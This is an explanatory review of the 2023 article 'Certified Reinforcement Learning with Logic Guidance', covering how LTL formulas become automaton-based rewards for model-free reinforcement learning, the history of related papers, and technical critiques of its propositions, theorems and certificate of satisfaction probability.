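# "Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance" by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate

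## The problem the article addresses and the papers behind it

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2023), by Hosein Hasanbeig, Daniel Kroening and Alessandro Abate, is about training an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, on a task written as a logical formula. It appeared in volume 322 of *Artificial Intelligence* as article 103949, in a special issue titled "Risk-aware Autonomous Systems: Theory and Practice". All three did the work at Oxford's Department of Computer Science. By publication, Hasanbeig had moved to Microsoft Research, and Kroening listed both Magdalen College, Oxford, and Amazon as affiliations. Abate was still in the department.

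The authors call their method Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning, or LCRL. The user supplies the formula, a program turns it into a reward, and the agent learns from that reward by trial and error in an unknown environment. Their central claim is that, under certain assumptions, the agent learns the behaviour most likely to make the formula true. The method also outputs the probability of success, which is what "certified" in the title refers to.

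### Learning on a small grid

A robot moves on a slippery floor of five by five cells. At each step it chooses up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise slides in one of the other three directions. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

This floor is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. It has 25 states, one per cell, and four actions. The article uses a much broader definition that covers finite grids like this one but also lets states and actions be vectors of real numbers, such as a position or a steering force.

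A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Policies differ in how much reward they bring in, and the usual yardstick is the expected discounted return. Write $r_n$ for the reward on move $n$, counting from zero. The return of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$U^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}r_n \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third move adds 0.81 to the return and the same reward on the sixth move adds about 0.59, so the robot does better to take the short way. An optimal policy has the highest return from every state. In a finite MDP with discounting, one such policy always takes a single fixed action in each state, whatever happened earlier. That fact is convenient for the mathematics and, for some tasks, a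 nuisance.

Anyone who knew all the slip probabilities could compute the optimal policy directly. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that the agent knows none of them. It could estimate them first and then plan with the estimates, which is model-based learning. Model-free learning skips the estimates and works out from experience which actions are good. The standard example is Q-learning, in which the robot keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, 100 numbers on this grid. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it makes the correction

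$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\mu\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The bracket is the gap between the old number and the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the next cell. The learning rate $\mu$ sets how much of that gap the robot corrects in each update. In a finite MDP, the numbers converge to the true values under mild conditions, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The robot never needs the table of transition probabilities, which would have 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 entries even for this small grid.

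### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

Q-learning maximises whatever reward it is given, so the behaviour it learns depends on the reward. For example, a grid might have one cell labelled $a$, another labelled $b$, and a few unsafe cells labelled $u$. If the task is only to reach $a$, a reward of 1 at $a$ is enough.

Now suppose the task is to reach $a$ and then $b$. If only $b$ gives a reward, the robot goes straight to $b$. If both give one, the robot may collect more reward by repeatedly stepping off $a$ and back on than by going to $b$. An engineer could give a reward only after the robot has visited both in the right order, but a policy with one fixed action per cell may still be unable to complete the task. Suppose the robot starts in a corridor with $a$ at the left end and $b$ at the right. It has to go left from the starting cell the first time and right the second time, and under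 such a policy it can do both only by slipping.

Rewards can also fail in a different way when a task must be repeated for ever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making progress at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. If the task is to keep making progress for ever, however often, the first policy is better. But a reward of 1 for each bit of progress averages 0.1 per step under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, so a learner that maximises reward picks the second, even if $\gamma$ is moved closer to 1.

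Penalties for entering $u$ need tuning as well. If the penalty is too small, the robot still gains by taking a short cut through $u$. If it is too large, the robot may do best by staying where it is. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe this kind of reward design as "tedious parameter tuning" and add that the agents it produces can be brittle, with policies that are hard to interpret.

### Tasks as formulas

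Their alternative is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of states, which goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Its smallest statements are labels such as $a$, $b$ and $u$, and the ordinary connectives "and" ($\wedge$) and "not" ($\neg$) join them. Four operators bring in time:

- Next: $\bigcirc\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds from the following step on.
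- Until: $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ holds if $\varphi_2$ holds at some step and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before it.
- Eventually: $\Diamond\varphi$ is short for $true\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, so $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- Always: $\Box\varphi$ is short for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$, so $\varphi$ never fails.

The tasks on the grid then have quite short formulas. "Reach $a$, then $b$" is $\Diamond(a\wedge\Diamond b)$. "Visit $a$ and $b$ forever" is $\Box\Diamond a\wedge\Box\Diamond b$. Here $\Diamond a$ means that the robot eventually visits $a$, and the $\Box$ in front makes that true at every step, so the visits never end. "Never enter $u$" is $\Box\neg u$.

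A formula requires only what it states, so the first one lets the robot visit $b$ before $a$, as long as it visits $b$ again after $a$. A user who wants to forbid this has to add $\neg b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$, "no $b$ until $a$".

A formula is true or false of a single run, which is an infinite sequence of states. On a slippery floor, the same policy can produce many runs. The satisfaction probability, written $\Pr(s^{\pi}\models\varphi)$, is the probability that a run from $s$ under policy $\pi$ makes $\varphi$ true. Suppose every route between $a$ and $b$ passes close to $u$, and even the safest crossing carries a 1% risk of sliding into $u$. A robot that starts on $a$ and only has to reach $b$ without touching $u$ can succeed with probability 0.99. If it has to go back and forth forever, it survives a hundred crossings with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and the satisfaction probability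 of the endless task is zero under every policy.

Problem 1 of the article puts the goal in these terms. Given an MDP and a formula $\varphi$, find

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\sup_{\pi\in\mathcal{D}}\Pr(s^{\pi}\models\varphi)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

and find the maximum, $\Pr_{\max}(s\models\varphi)$, as well. Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of policies with one fixed action per state. Read strictly, that excludes the robot in the corridor, which needs a memory; the authors supply one by adding to each state a record of how far the task has progressed. It is also worth noticing how little a maximum promises on its own. If the best possible policy succeeds three times in ten, a method that finds it has solved the problem, which is a good reason to want the number along with the policy.

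### The papers from 2018 to 2022

The article brings together about five years of work, beginning with *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018), a January 2018 preprint that handled finite MDPs. Earlier methods mostly estimated the transition probabilities and translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that can become enormous. The preprint used Q-learning with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is more compact, and calculated the satisfaction probability in a separate procedure that ran alongside the learning.

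Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) next extended the work to continuous states in *Logically-Constrained Neural Fitted Q-iteration*, a paper for the 2019 AAMAS conference. They replaced the table of Q-values with small neural networks, one for each automaton state, and trained a simulated Mars rover to visit two targets in order. On one of their two maps, the networks reached a 99% success rate from 7,168 samples, while a method that divided the map into fine cells needed 27,886 for the same rate.

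The first version of the article, the preprint *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), followed in February 2019. It brought the finite and continuous cases under one framework, with proofs only for the finite case, and added the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a test.

Later that year, the group worked with three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania on *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros et al., 2019), a paper for the control conference CDC. In this paper, the labels are random, so a target or an obstacle is in a given cell only with some probability. In one test, as in the endless crossing above, the probability of satisfying the task was zero, but the algorithm still returned a policy that came as close to the task as it could.

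*Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2019), a short overview for the OVERLAY workshop, describes the whole research programme as its authors saw it then, including safety "during and after learning". *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, which the same three presented at AAMAS in 2020, addresses safety during learning. Many exploration methods assume that the agent can always return from any state it reaches, or that visiting an unsafe state does no lasting harm. Neither assumption holds for a robot that can drive off a ledge. The cautious method requires neither, and surrounds the learner with what the paper calls an adaptive safe padding, which balances the speed of exploration against the risk of an accident. The three tested the method on slippery grids and on the game Pacman.

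The remaining step was to handle continuous actions, which the workshop overview credits to a 2019 preprint by Yuan, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening. In that preprint, a simulated rover retraced the path of NASA's Opportunity around a Martian crater. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, presented at the FORMATS conference in 2020, also deals with continuous actions. It uses actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses the actions and another scores them, and it is one source of the rover and cart-pole benchmarks in the 2023 article. Cai and others (2021), including Hasanbeig and Abate, applied this kind of policy-gradient learning to robot motion planning with many state and action dimensions. Abate and Kroening advised Hasanbeig's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020). A paper at the QEST conference in 2022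 presented the LCRL software, which users can import into a Python project.

### Who was first

Hasanbeig and colleagues, at Oxford, date the start of their work on model-free learning for LTL to their preprint of January 2018, in which they announced the first such algorithm. In October 2018 Hahn and colleagues, at Liverpool and Boulder, announced "the first solution" for omega-regular objectives, a class that includes everything LTL can express. They too had replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, but they used a different construction and a different reward. Hahn's group traced the problem back to Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, whose algorithm they classed as model-free and showed could fail. Hasanbeig and colleagues class the same algorithm as one that depends on estimated transition probabilities.

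In their 2019 papers, the Oxford authors wrote that Hahn's group had "taken up" their work. The 2023 article does not use that phrase and lists the Hahn paper, published at TACAS 2019, among later research. The Oxford preprint predates the Hahn group's work by about nine months, but it is less clear whether it already solved the problem, because Hahn's group produced a small MDP on which, they argued, the Oxford reward can favour the wrong action. Hasanbeig and colleagues replied in the CDC paper that the critics had overlooked that the algorithm allows a discount factor of exactly 1. That reply is hard to reconcile with the 2018 preprint, which defines the factor as strictly below 1, and the 2023 proof uses a different discounting rule.

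### What the article adds and what it leaves out

The authors present the 2023 article as a summary and extension of seven earlier publications. They list new definitions, propositions and theorems, an analysis of how the learning problem grows with the length of the formula, and experiments harder than those in the conference papers. Their example of a harder experiment, Montezuma's Revenge, is not in the conference papers but was already in the 2019 preprint.

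The article puts off the cases where the user doesn't know the formula in advance or there is more than one agent. The largest omission is safety during training, which the workshop overview had counted as part of the programme. The article calls it a "semantically-different research area", cites the cautious-exploration paper, and leaves combining the two to future work. An agent that is learning to satisfy $\Box\neg u$ may therefore enter $u$ any number of times during training, and the guarantee covers only its final policy. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would need separate protection while it learns, such as the padding or a "shield", a component from other researchers' work that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In the original version of the shield, however, the designer must already have an abstract model of the environment, and the shield has to stay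 switched on after training.

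## How a temporal logic formula becomes a reward

A formula such as $\Box\Diamond a\wedge\Box\Diamond b$ is true or false of a whole infinite run, but Q-learning needs a numerical reward after every move. LCRL therefore uses an automaton, which a program generates from the formula. The agent tracks the automaton's state as it moves and receives a reward whenever the automaton enters a state that advances the task.

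### From formula to automaton

An automaton here is a finite-state machine that reads the label of each cell the agent enters and changes state according to a fixed table. For "reach $a$, then $b$" it needs three states: $q_1$ before the first $a$, $q_2$ while $b$ is still missing, and $q_3$ once $b$ has been reached after $a$. Since a run never ends and so has no final state, a generalised Büchi automaton uses a list of accepting sets $F_1,\dots,F_f$, each a set of automaton states, and accepts a run that visits every set infinitely often. In this example the only accepting set is $\{q_3\}$, and the machine stays in $q_3$ once it arrives.

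Formulas such as $\Diamond\Box b$, "from some point on, always $b$", are harder. No finite part of a run shows whether the run satisfies this formula, because another label may still follow any number of $b$s in a row. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. A non-deterministic one can, because it allows several next states for the same label and accepts a run if some sequence of choices meets the acceptance condition. But in a random environment, the right choice may depend on slips that have not happened yet.

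The traditional solution is the deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA), which keeps the fixed transition table but has a more complicated acceptance rule. It has pairs of sets $(G_i,B_i)$ and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often.

Hasanbeig and colleagues use a limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA), in which a run makes at most one free choice of this kind. Its states fall into an initial part, $Q_N$, and an accepting part, $Q_D$. The accepting part contains all the accepting sets. Each label there leads to exactly one next state, and no transition leaves that part. The automaton moves from the initial part to the accepting part by an ε-transition, which changes its state without reading a label.

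The translation comes from Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. A jump amounts to a guess about which "always" sub-formulas will eventually hold forever, and the accepting part checks the guess. The article's example is $a\wedge\bigcirc(\Diamond\Box a\vee\Diamond\Box b)$, which means that $a$ holds now and, from some later point on, either $a$ holds forever or $b$ does. After reading the first $a$, the automaton stays in a state $q_1$, where it can read any label. From there it can jump to $q_2$, where the run fails if it reads anything but $a$, or to $q_3$, where the run fails if it reads anything but $b$.

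LCRL adds an action $\varepsilon_q$ for every jump to a state $q$, so the agent chooses when to jump. This action moves the automaton to $q$ with probability 1 and leaves the agent where it is. If the agent is in a cell labelled $b$ that it cannot leave, $\varepsilon_{q_3}$ succeeds and $\varepsilon_{q_2}$ fails. A wrong guess ends the exploration, so the agent learns when to jump the same way it learns where to steer.

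### Why the size of the automaton matters

The agent has to learn what to do in every combination of environment state and automaton state, so it has less to learn when the automaton is smaller. The article's argument for the LDGBA concerns LTL\GU, the fragment of LTL in which no "until" appears inside an "always". For a formula of length $n$ in this fragment, there is an LDGBA with $2^{O(n)}$ states, while an equivalent DRA can need $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. For $n = 5$, ignoring the constants hidden in the $O$, that is 32 states compared with about 4.3 billion.

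Kini and Viswanathan, in *Limit Deterministic and Probabilistic Automata for LTL\GU*, gave a singly exponential construction for the fragment. They treat "eventually" as a separate operator, so $\Box\Diamond a$ belongs to the fragment even though $\Diamond$ can be defined using "until". A formula like $\Box(b\,\mathsf{U}\,a)$ falls outside it. All the formulas that the article prints for its experiments are in the fragment.

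For full LTL, limit-deterministic automata lose their size advantage over DRAs in the worst case. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations to both that match the optimal doubly exponential bound. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that LDGBAs are "therefore" smaller in practice. Equal worst-case bounds don't imply that, though it is plausible because many useful tasks lie in the fragment where the advantage holds. For the task of repeatedly visiting two areas forever while avoiding a third, the article's LDGBA has three states and the DRA from earlier work has six.

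The LDGBA also makes the reward simpler because it has only sets to visit and none to avoid. With a DRA, each pair $(G_i,B_i)$ needs its own reward for visiting one set and avoiding the other.

### Tracking the task while moving

The product MDP pairs the environment's state $s$ with the automaton's state $q$. If $L(s')$ is the label of the new cell and $\Delta$ the automaton's table, an ordinary action $a$ has the transition probabilities

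$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=P(s,a,s')\quad\text{if } q'=\Delta(q,L(s')),$$

and 0 otherwise. The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows.

The product MDP gives the robot in the corridor the memory it lacked. Its starting cell paired with $q_1$ and the same cell paired with $q_2$ are different states, so a policy with one fixed action per state can go left to $a$ from one and right to $b$ from the other. On the original grid, this corresponds to a finite-memory policy.

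A grid of 25 cells and a three-state automaton make 75 product states, but the agent never has to list them. It stores the current automaton state, reads the label of the cell it just entered, and looks up the next automaton state in the table. These steps don't require the transition probabilities, so the method remains model-free.

### The accepting frontier

An agent that earned a reward for every visit to an accepting set could visit the same set over and over. To prevent this, Hasanbeig and colleagues keep a list of the accepting sets that the agent still has to visit in the current round, the accepting frontier $\mathbb{A}$. It starts out with all the sets. When the automaton enters a set $F_j$ in the frontier, the agent earns a reward and the rule removes $F_j$. If $F_j$ was the last one left, a new round begins with every set except $F_j$. If the automaton has only one accepting set,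 the frontier never changes and every visit earns a reward. With $q'$ for the automaton state after the move, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}r_p & \text{if } q' \text{ lies in a set in } \mathbb{A},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_p$ is any positive number.

For "visit $a$ and $b$ forever", a simple automaton has a state $q_a$ that it enters on reading $a$, a state $q_b$ that it enters on reading $b$, and a neutral state $q_0$ for cells with neither label. The accepting sets are $F_a=\{q_a\}$ and $F_b=\{q_b\}$. Suppose the agent passes through $a$, a neutral cell, $a$, $b$, a neutral cell and $a$:

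| Label | Frontier before | Reward | Frontier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $F_a, F_b$ | $r_p$ | $F_b$ |
| neutral | $F_b$ | 0 | $F_b$ |
| $a$ | $F_b$ | 0 | $F_b$ |
| $b$ | $F_b$ | $r_p$ | $F_a$ |
| neutral | $F_a$ | 0 | $F_a$ |
| $a$ | $F_a$ | $r_p$ | $F_b$ |

The second visit to $a$ gives no reward, because the agent has not visited $b$ since the first. The agent therefore cannot collect repeated rewards by stepping on and off $a$, as it could with the hand-written reward.

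### A discount that ignores delay

LCRL replaces the constant discount factor with a state-dependent discount:

$$\gamma=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if the move earns a reward},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

The first reward counts in full, the second counts $\eta$ times as much, the third $\eta^2$ times, and the number of moves in between makes no difference. A run with $K$ rewards in total has the return

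$$r_p\left(1+\eta+\dots+\eta^{K-1}\right)=r_p\,\frac{1-\eta^{K}}{1-\eta}.$$

With $r_p=1$ and $\eta=0.9$, the three rewards in the table add up to 2.71, and a run that earns rewards forever has a return of 10. (The article's own formula for the return puts a count of the rewards received at the current state in the exponent. Its Q-learning update and its proofs only work out with a count of all the rewards so far, as here.)

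This deals with the example from Hahn's group, because the slow policy that is certain to make progress now has a return of 10 and the fifty-fifty gamble has a return of 5. The article's optimality theorem generalises this result. For $\eta$ close enough to 1, a policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

### Does the automaton's state determine the frontier?

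The reward depends on the frontier, but the product state contains only $s$ and $q$. If the same product state can occur with different frontiers, the same move will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, for reasons the agent cannot observe. Proposition 1 of the article is meant to rule this out. According to the proposition, the frontier depends only on the automaton's current state, not on its earlier states.

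A small example, which is not in the article, shows that this is false for some automata. Three cells lie in a row: $a$ on the left, a neutral cell $m$ in the middle, $b$ on the right. The robot moves left or right and never slips. Its task is to visit $a$ and $b$ forever, and the automaton is the one behind the table, which returns to $q_0$ on any neutral cell. This automaton is deterministic and accepts exactly the right runs. (The article's definition also wants the starting state in the initial part. An extra state with a jump to $q_0$ would satisfy it and change nothing else.)

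When the robot arrives at $m$ from $a$, the product state is $(m,q_0)$ and the frontier is $\{F_b\}$. When it arrives from $b$, the product state is again $(m,q_0)$, but the frontier is $\{F_a\}$. A policy with one fixed action per product state has to go the same way both times. If it goes left, the robot shuttles between $a$ and $m$ and earns only one reward. Going right fails in the same way. Every such policy satisfies the formula with probability zero, while a robot that alternated would satisfy it with probability one.

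A slippery test grid may not reveal the problem, because a robot that sometimes slips the wrong way at $m$ reaches both ends infinitely often whatever its policy. Choosing a direction at random at $m$ would also get the robot to both ends, and the article allows an even random choice between actions of equal value, which it calls a semi-deterministic policy. But the values must be exactly equal, and nothing in the construction guarantees that.

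The proof in the appendix numbers the "always" sub-formulas so that an inner one comes before any that contains it. It assumes that the automaton checks them in this order, so that the frontier is $\{F_i,\dots,F_f\}$ during the check of number $i$. It then argues that if the automaton returned to the same state with a different frontier, some later set $F_j$ must already have been removed. From this it infers that sub-formula $j$ is part of sub-formula $i$, which contradicts the numbering. That inference fails for $\Box\Diamond a\wedge\Box\Diamond b$, because neither $\Box\Diamond a$ nor $\Box\Diamond b$ contains the other and the robot can visit the two cells in either order.

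Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio had already reported this failure in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), which tested the frontier reward from two earlier papers by Hasanbeig's group. Their robot had to keep returning to two rooms off a central corridor while staying out of four others. From the corridor, it reached the room it chose with probability 0.9 and otherwise stayed put, so it could never enter the other room by accident. Q-learning with the frontier reward learned a policy that failed the task, because no fixed choice in the corridor leads to both rooms. Oura and colleagues used an automaton with accepting sets on its transitions, but noted that they got the same result with accepting states, which the 2023 article uses. They also used an ordinary discount factor, but the failure comes from missing memory, which a different discount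 would not supply. The 2023 article does not cite their work.

### Two remedies

One remedy is an automaton whose state records which label must come next. After $a$ it moves to a state that it leaves only on $b$, and after $b$ to a state that it leaves only on $a$. The position $m$ then corresponds to two product states, so the robot can go right in one and left in the other. Judging by the labels on its transitions, the three-state automaton that Hasanbeig and colleagues draw for visiting $A$ and $B$ while avoiding $C$ appears to be of this type, since two of its states need a $B$ next and one needs an $A$. Their example therefore avoids the difficulty, but Proposition 1 covers more than this example.

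The drawback is that the automaton fixes an order. If it has a single accepting set, which it enters when a round is complete, the agent earns one reward per round. The trace in the table would then earn only one reward, on $b$, instead of three. Oura and colleagues compared such an automaton with their own method. Both learned to satisfy the task, but the single-set version took longer.

The other, more general remedy adds the frontier to the state. Oura and colleagues attach a vector of zeros and ones to the automaton, with one entry per accepting set. An entry turns to 1 when the agent visits its set, and the whole vector resets to zero once the agent has visited every set. They prove that the enlarged automaton accepts the same runs as the original. They estimate that it is about $(2^f-1)/f$ times the size of the single-set automaton for $f$ accepting sets, which is 1.5 times for two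 sets and about 102 times for ten.

Cai, Hasanbeig, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic*, do much the same with product states $(s,q,T)$, where $T$ holds the sets not yet visited. They cite Oura's work and write that recording the visits "might be essential" for a purely deterministic policy, so it is odd that Proposition 1, published two years later, includes no such record. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, build $T$ into the automaton and warn that a plain LDGBA may fail with deterministic policies.

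With the frontier in the state, the reward again depends only on the state and the action. A theorem about finite MDPs requires rewards of this kind, and Hasanbeig and colleagues used it in their 2019 control paper to justify searching for a policy with one fixed action per state.

### Three ways to learn

The reward does not depend on a particular learning algorithm, and Hasanbeig and colleagues describe three.

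**Finite states and actions.** Here LCRL uses Q-learning with a table that has one number for each product state and action. On the five-by-five grid with a three-state automaton and no jumps, the table has 300 numbers instead of the 100 needed without the automaton. The update is the usual one, except that $\gamma$ is $\eta$ after a reward and 1 otherwise. After each move, the agent updates the automaton state and the frontier. An episode ends when the agent runs out of moves or the automaton reaches a dead end, for instance after the robot has entered a forbidden cell. The agent then goes back to the start.

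When states are continuous and actions are finite, LCRL replaces the table with the networks from the first Mars rover paper, one per automaton state, each with a single hidden layer. The agent explores and stores its experiences before training begins. Training starts with the networks for the accepting states and works back towards the initial state, so that the value of finishing the task spreads to the earlier stages. When a move takes the automaton from $q_i$ to $q_j$, the training target for $q_i$'s network includes the estimate from $q_j$'s network. The authors also tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input. It performed poorly, which they attributed to the network treating some automaton states as close to each other without any basis in the automaton.

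**Continuous actions.** When actions are continuous, such as a steering force or a motor speed, the agent can't compare them all one by one. Dividing the range into steps doesn't help much, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of things to control. LCRL uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method. Each automaton state has its own actor and critic, a slowly changing copy of each to steady the training, and a separate store of experiences. The largest automaton in the experiments has 13 states, so LCRL needs 52 networks for it. Cai and colleagues use the same design with $T$ in the state, and add a bonus for reaching a new automaton state within a round, in a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

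The neural versions change the reward rule by adding a small random amount to every reward, including the zeros, to stop network weights from staying identical. Every move then earns a positive reward, so the discount rule, read literally, would apply $\eta$ at every step and delay would matter again. The printed algorithms for both neural learners use a $\gamma$ that does not depend on the state.

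## What "certified" means and where the guarantee stops

The word "certified" rests on two results. By Theorem 1, if η is close enough to 1, a policy that maximizes expected return on the product MDP also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. A corollary then shows how to calculate that probability from the learned values. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe this as a way to "quantify the degree of safety" of a policy.

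### Why the most rewarded policy succeeds most often

If a policy fixes the action in every state of a finite product MDP, then with probability 1 a run ends up in a recurrent class, which is a set of states that it never leaves and all of which it visits infinitely often. If the class contains a state from every accepting set, the run satisfies the formula. The frontier then keeps resetting, so the rewards never stop and the return is $r_p/(1-\eta)$.

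If the class misses an accepting set, the run fails. It may still collect rewards along the way, but the missing set stays in the frontier and no new round can begin. The run therefore earns some finite number $J$ of rewards, with the return $r_p(1-\eta^{J})/(1-\eta)$. Averaging over successful and failing runs gives

$$U^{\pi}(s)=\frac{r_p}{1-\eta}\Big[\Pr(s^{\pi}\models\varphi)+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[(1-\eta^{J})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}\big]\Big],$$

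where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}$ is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a successful one. The factor in front is the same for every policy, so the bracket alone decides which policy wins. As η approaches 1, so does $\eta^{J}$ for any finite $J$. The second term disappears and only the satisfaction probability is left. If the policy with the highest return had a lower satisfaction probability than some other policy, the other policy would have the higher return for η close enough to 1, which is a contradiction.

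That last step is valid in a finite MDP because there are only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so some η is close enough to 1 for all of them. With continuous states or actions, there may be infinitely many policies, each needing an η closer to 1 than the one before, and then no single η works. The article states Theorem 1 for MDPs in general, but the proof covers only finite MDPs. Hasanbeig and colleagues made this restriction explicit in the February 2020 version of their preprint.

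The theorem also compares only policies that choose their actions based on $s$ and $q$. In the three-cell row, where Proposition 1 fails, even the best such policy has a satisfaction probability of zero.

According to a separate corollary, when no policy can satisfy the task, the algorithm finds the policy "closest" to satisfying the formula, the one whose runs visit the most distinct accepting sets. The reward doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one policy always visits one accepting set, while another visits two with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. With $r_p=1$, the first has an expected return of 1 and the second less than 0.2, so maximizing expected return selects the policy that never visits more than one set.

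### The certificate and its error

The certificate is the optimal value, rescaled so that certain success counts as 1:

$$\Pr_{\max}(s\models\varphi)=\frac{1-\eta}{r_p}\,U^{\pi^*}(s).$$

The proof of this equation takes the limit as η approaches 1. For any η that a user can set, the right-hand side equals the satisfaction probability of $\pi^*$ plus the second term in the bracket above. That term is never negative, so even with perfectly learned values, any error in the certificate is an overestimate, which is the wrong kind of error for a number meant to express safety.

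The error can also change which policy the learner picks. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.80 and its failing runs receive no rewards, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.79 and its failing runs receive two rewards each. Policy A scores 0.80 for every η. Policy B scores $0.79+0.21(1-\eta^2)$, which is 0.830 for η = 0.9. The learner then picks policy B, the worse policy, and certifies it at 0.830, which is higher than the true success probability of either policy.

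The table also includes the endless crossing from earlier, where the robot has a 1% risk of sliding into $u$ on each crossing. It earns a reward for every crossing it survives, so its score is $0.99(1-\eta)/(1-0.99\eta)$.

| η | Policy A | Policy B | Endless crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.090 |
| True probability | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0 |

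With η = 0.99, the certificate for the endless crossing is about 0.5, although every run eventually fails. The article's Q-learning experiments use an η of 0.95 or 0.99.

The ranking of policies A and B reverses near η = 0.976. If B's failing runs earned twenty rewards instead of two, it would reverse near 0.998. Theorem 1 gives no way to find this threshold, and calculating it requires the success probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, make the same objection to the reward schemes of Hahn's group. The threshold in those schemes depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so "no fixed choice can be certified in advance".

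Some tasks don't have this problem. For "reach $a$, then $b$", once the automaton enters its only accepting state, it never leaves. A failing run never reaches that state and gets no reward, so the certificate is exact for every η. The error matters for tasks in which a run can get rewards and still fail later, such as the endless crossing.

### The gap in the earlier proof

The Hahn group's criticism of the Oxford reward concerns an earlier version of the method, which used a constant discount factor. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) call that version "technically flawed" and credit *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, with demonstrating the flaw.

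The argument fails in the 2020 preprint's proof of Theorem 3. Theorem 2 guarantees a policy with a non-zero chance of success, and Theorem 3 guarantees one with the highest chance. To prove Theorem 3, Hasanbeig and colleagues write the expected return as $M(s)$ times the probability of reaching a region where the run can satisfy the formula. They then compare policies by that probability alone, as if $M(s)$ were the same for every policy.

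With a constant discount, $M$ depends on how often the rewards arrive. In the earlier example of slow but certain progress against a fifty-fifty gamble, the gamble yields about ten times as much reward per successful run when γ is close to 1, so its expected return is higher even though it is half as likely to succeed.

Under the state-dependent discount, $M$ is $r_p/(1-\eta)$ for every policy, which closes this gap. The preprint mentioned this discount as "a possible tuning strategy". The 2023 article introduces it just as tentatively, although the new proof depends on it.

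### An equation with too many solutions

The state-dependent discount also creates a problem for Q-learning, which is designed to solve the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution if every move has a discount factor below 1. But LCRL doesn't discount moves without a reward, and Xuan and colleagues use a three-state example to show that the equation can then have many solutions.

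From the state $s_1$, one action leads to $s_2$ and the other to $s_3$, and the agent stays forever in whichever it enters. Only $s_2$ is accepting. With rewards scaled so that success is worth 1, the equations are

$$V(s_2)=1-\eta+\eta V(s_2),\qquad V(s_3)=V(s_3).$$

The first equation gives $V(s_2)=1$, but any number solves the second. If $V(s_3)$ is 2, the agent prefers $s_3$, where it can never succeed. Q-learning doesn't correct the mistake, because the update in $s_3$ compares the value with itself and so never changes it. The article allows the starting values to be "arbitrary and finite".

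Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct solution is the only one if the value is zero throughout every recurrent class that contains no accepting state. Starting all values at zero meets this condition, because such a class gives no rewards and its values therefore stay at zero. Users of LCRL should therefore start all values at zero, even if the article permits other starting values.

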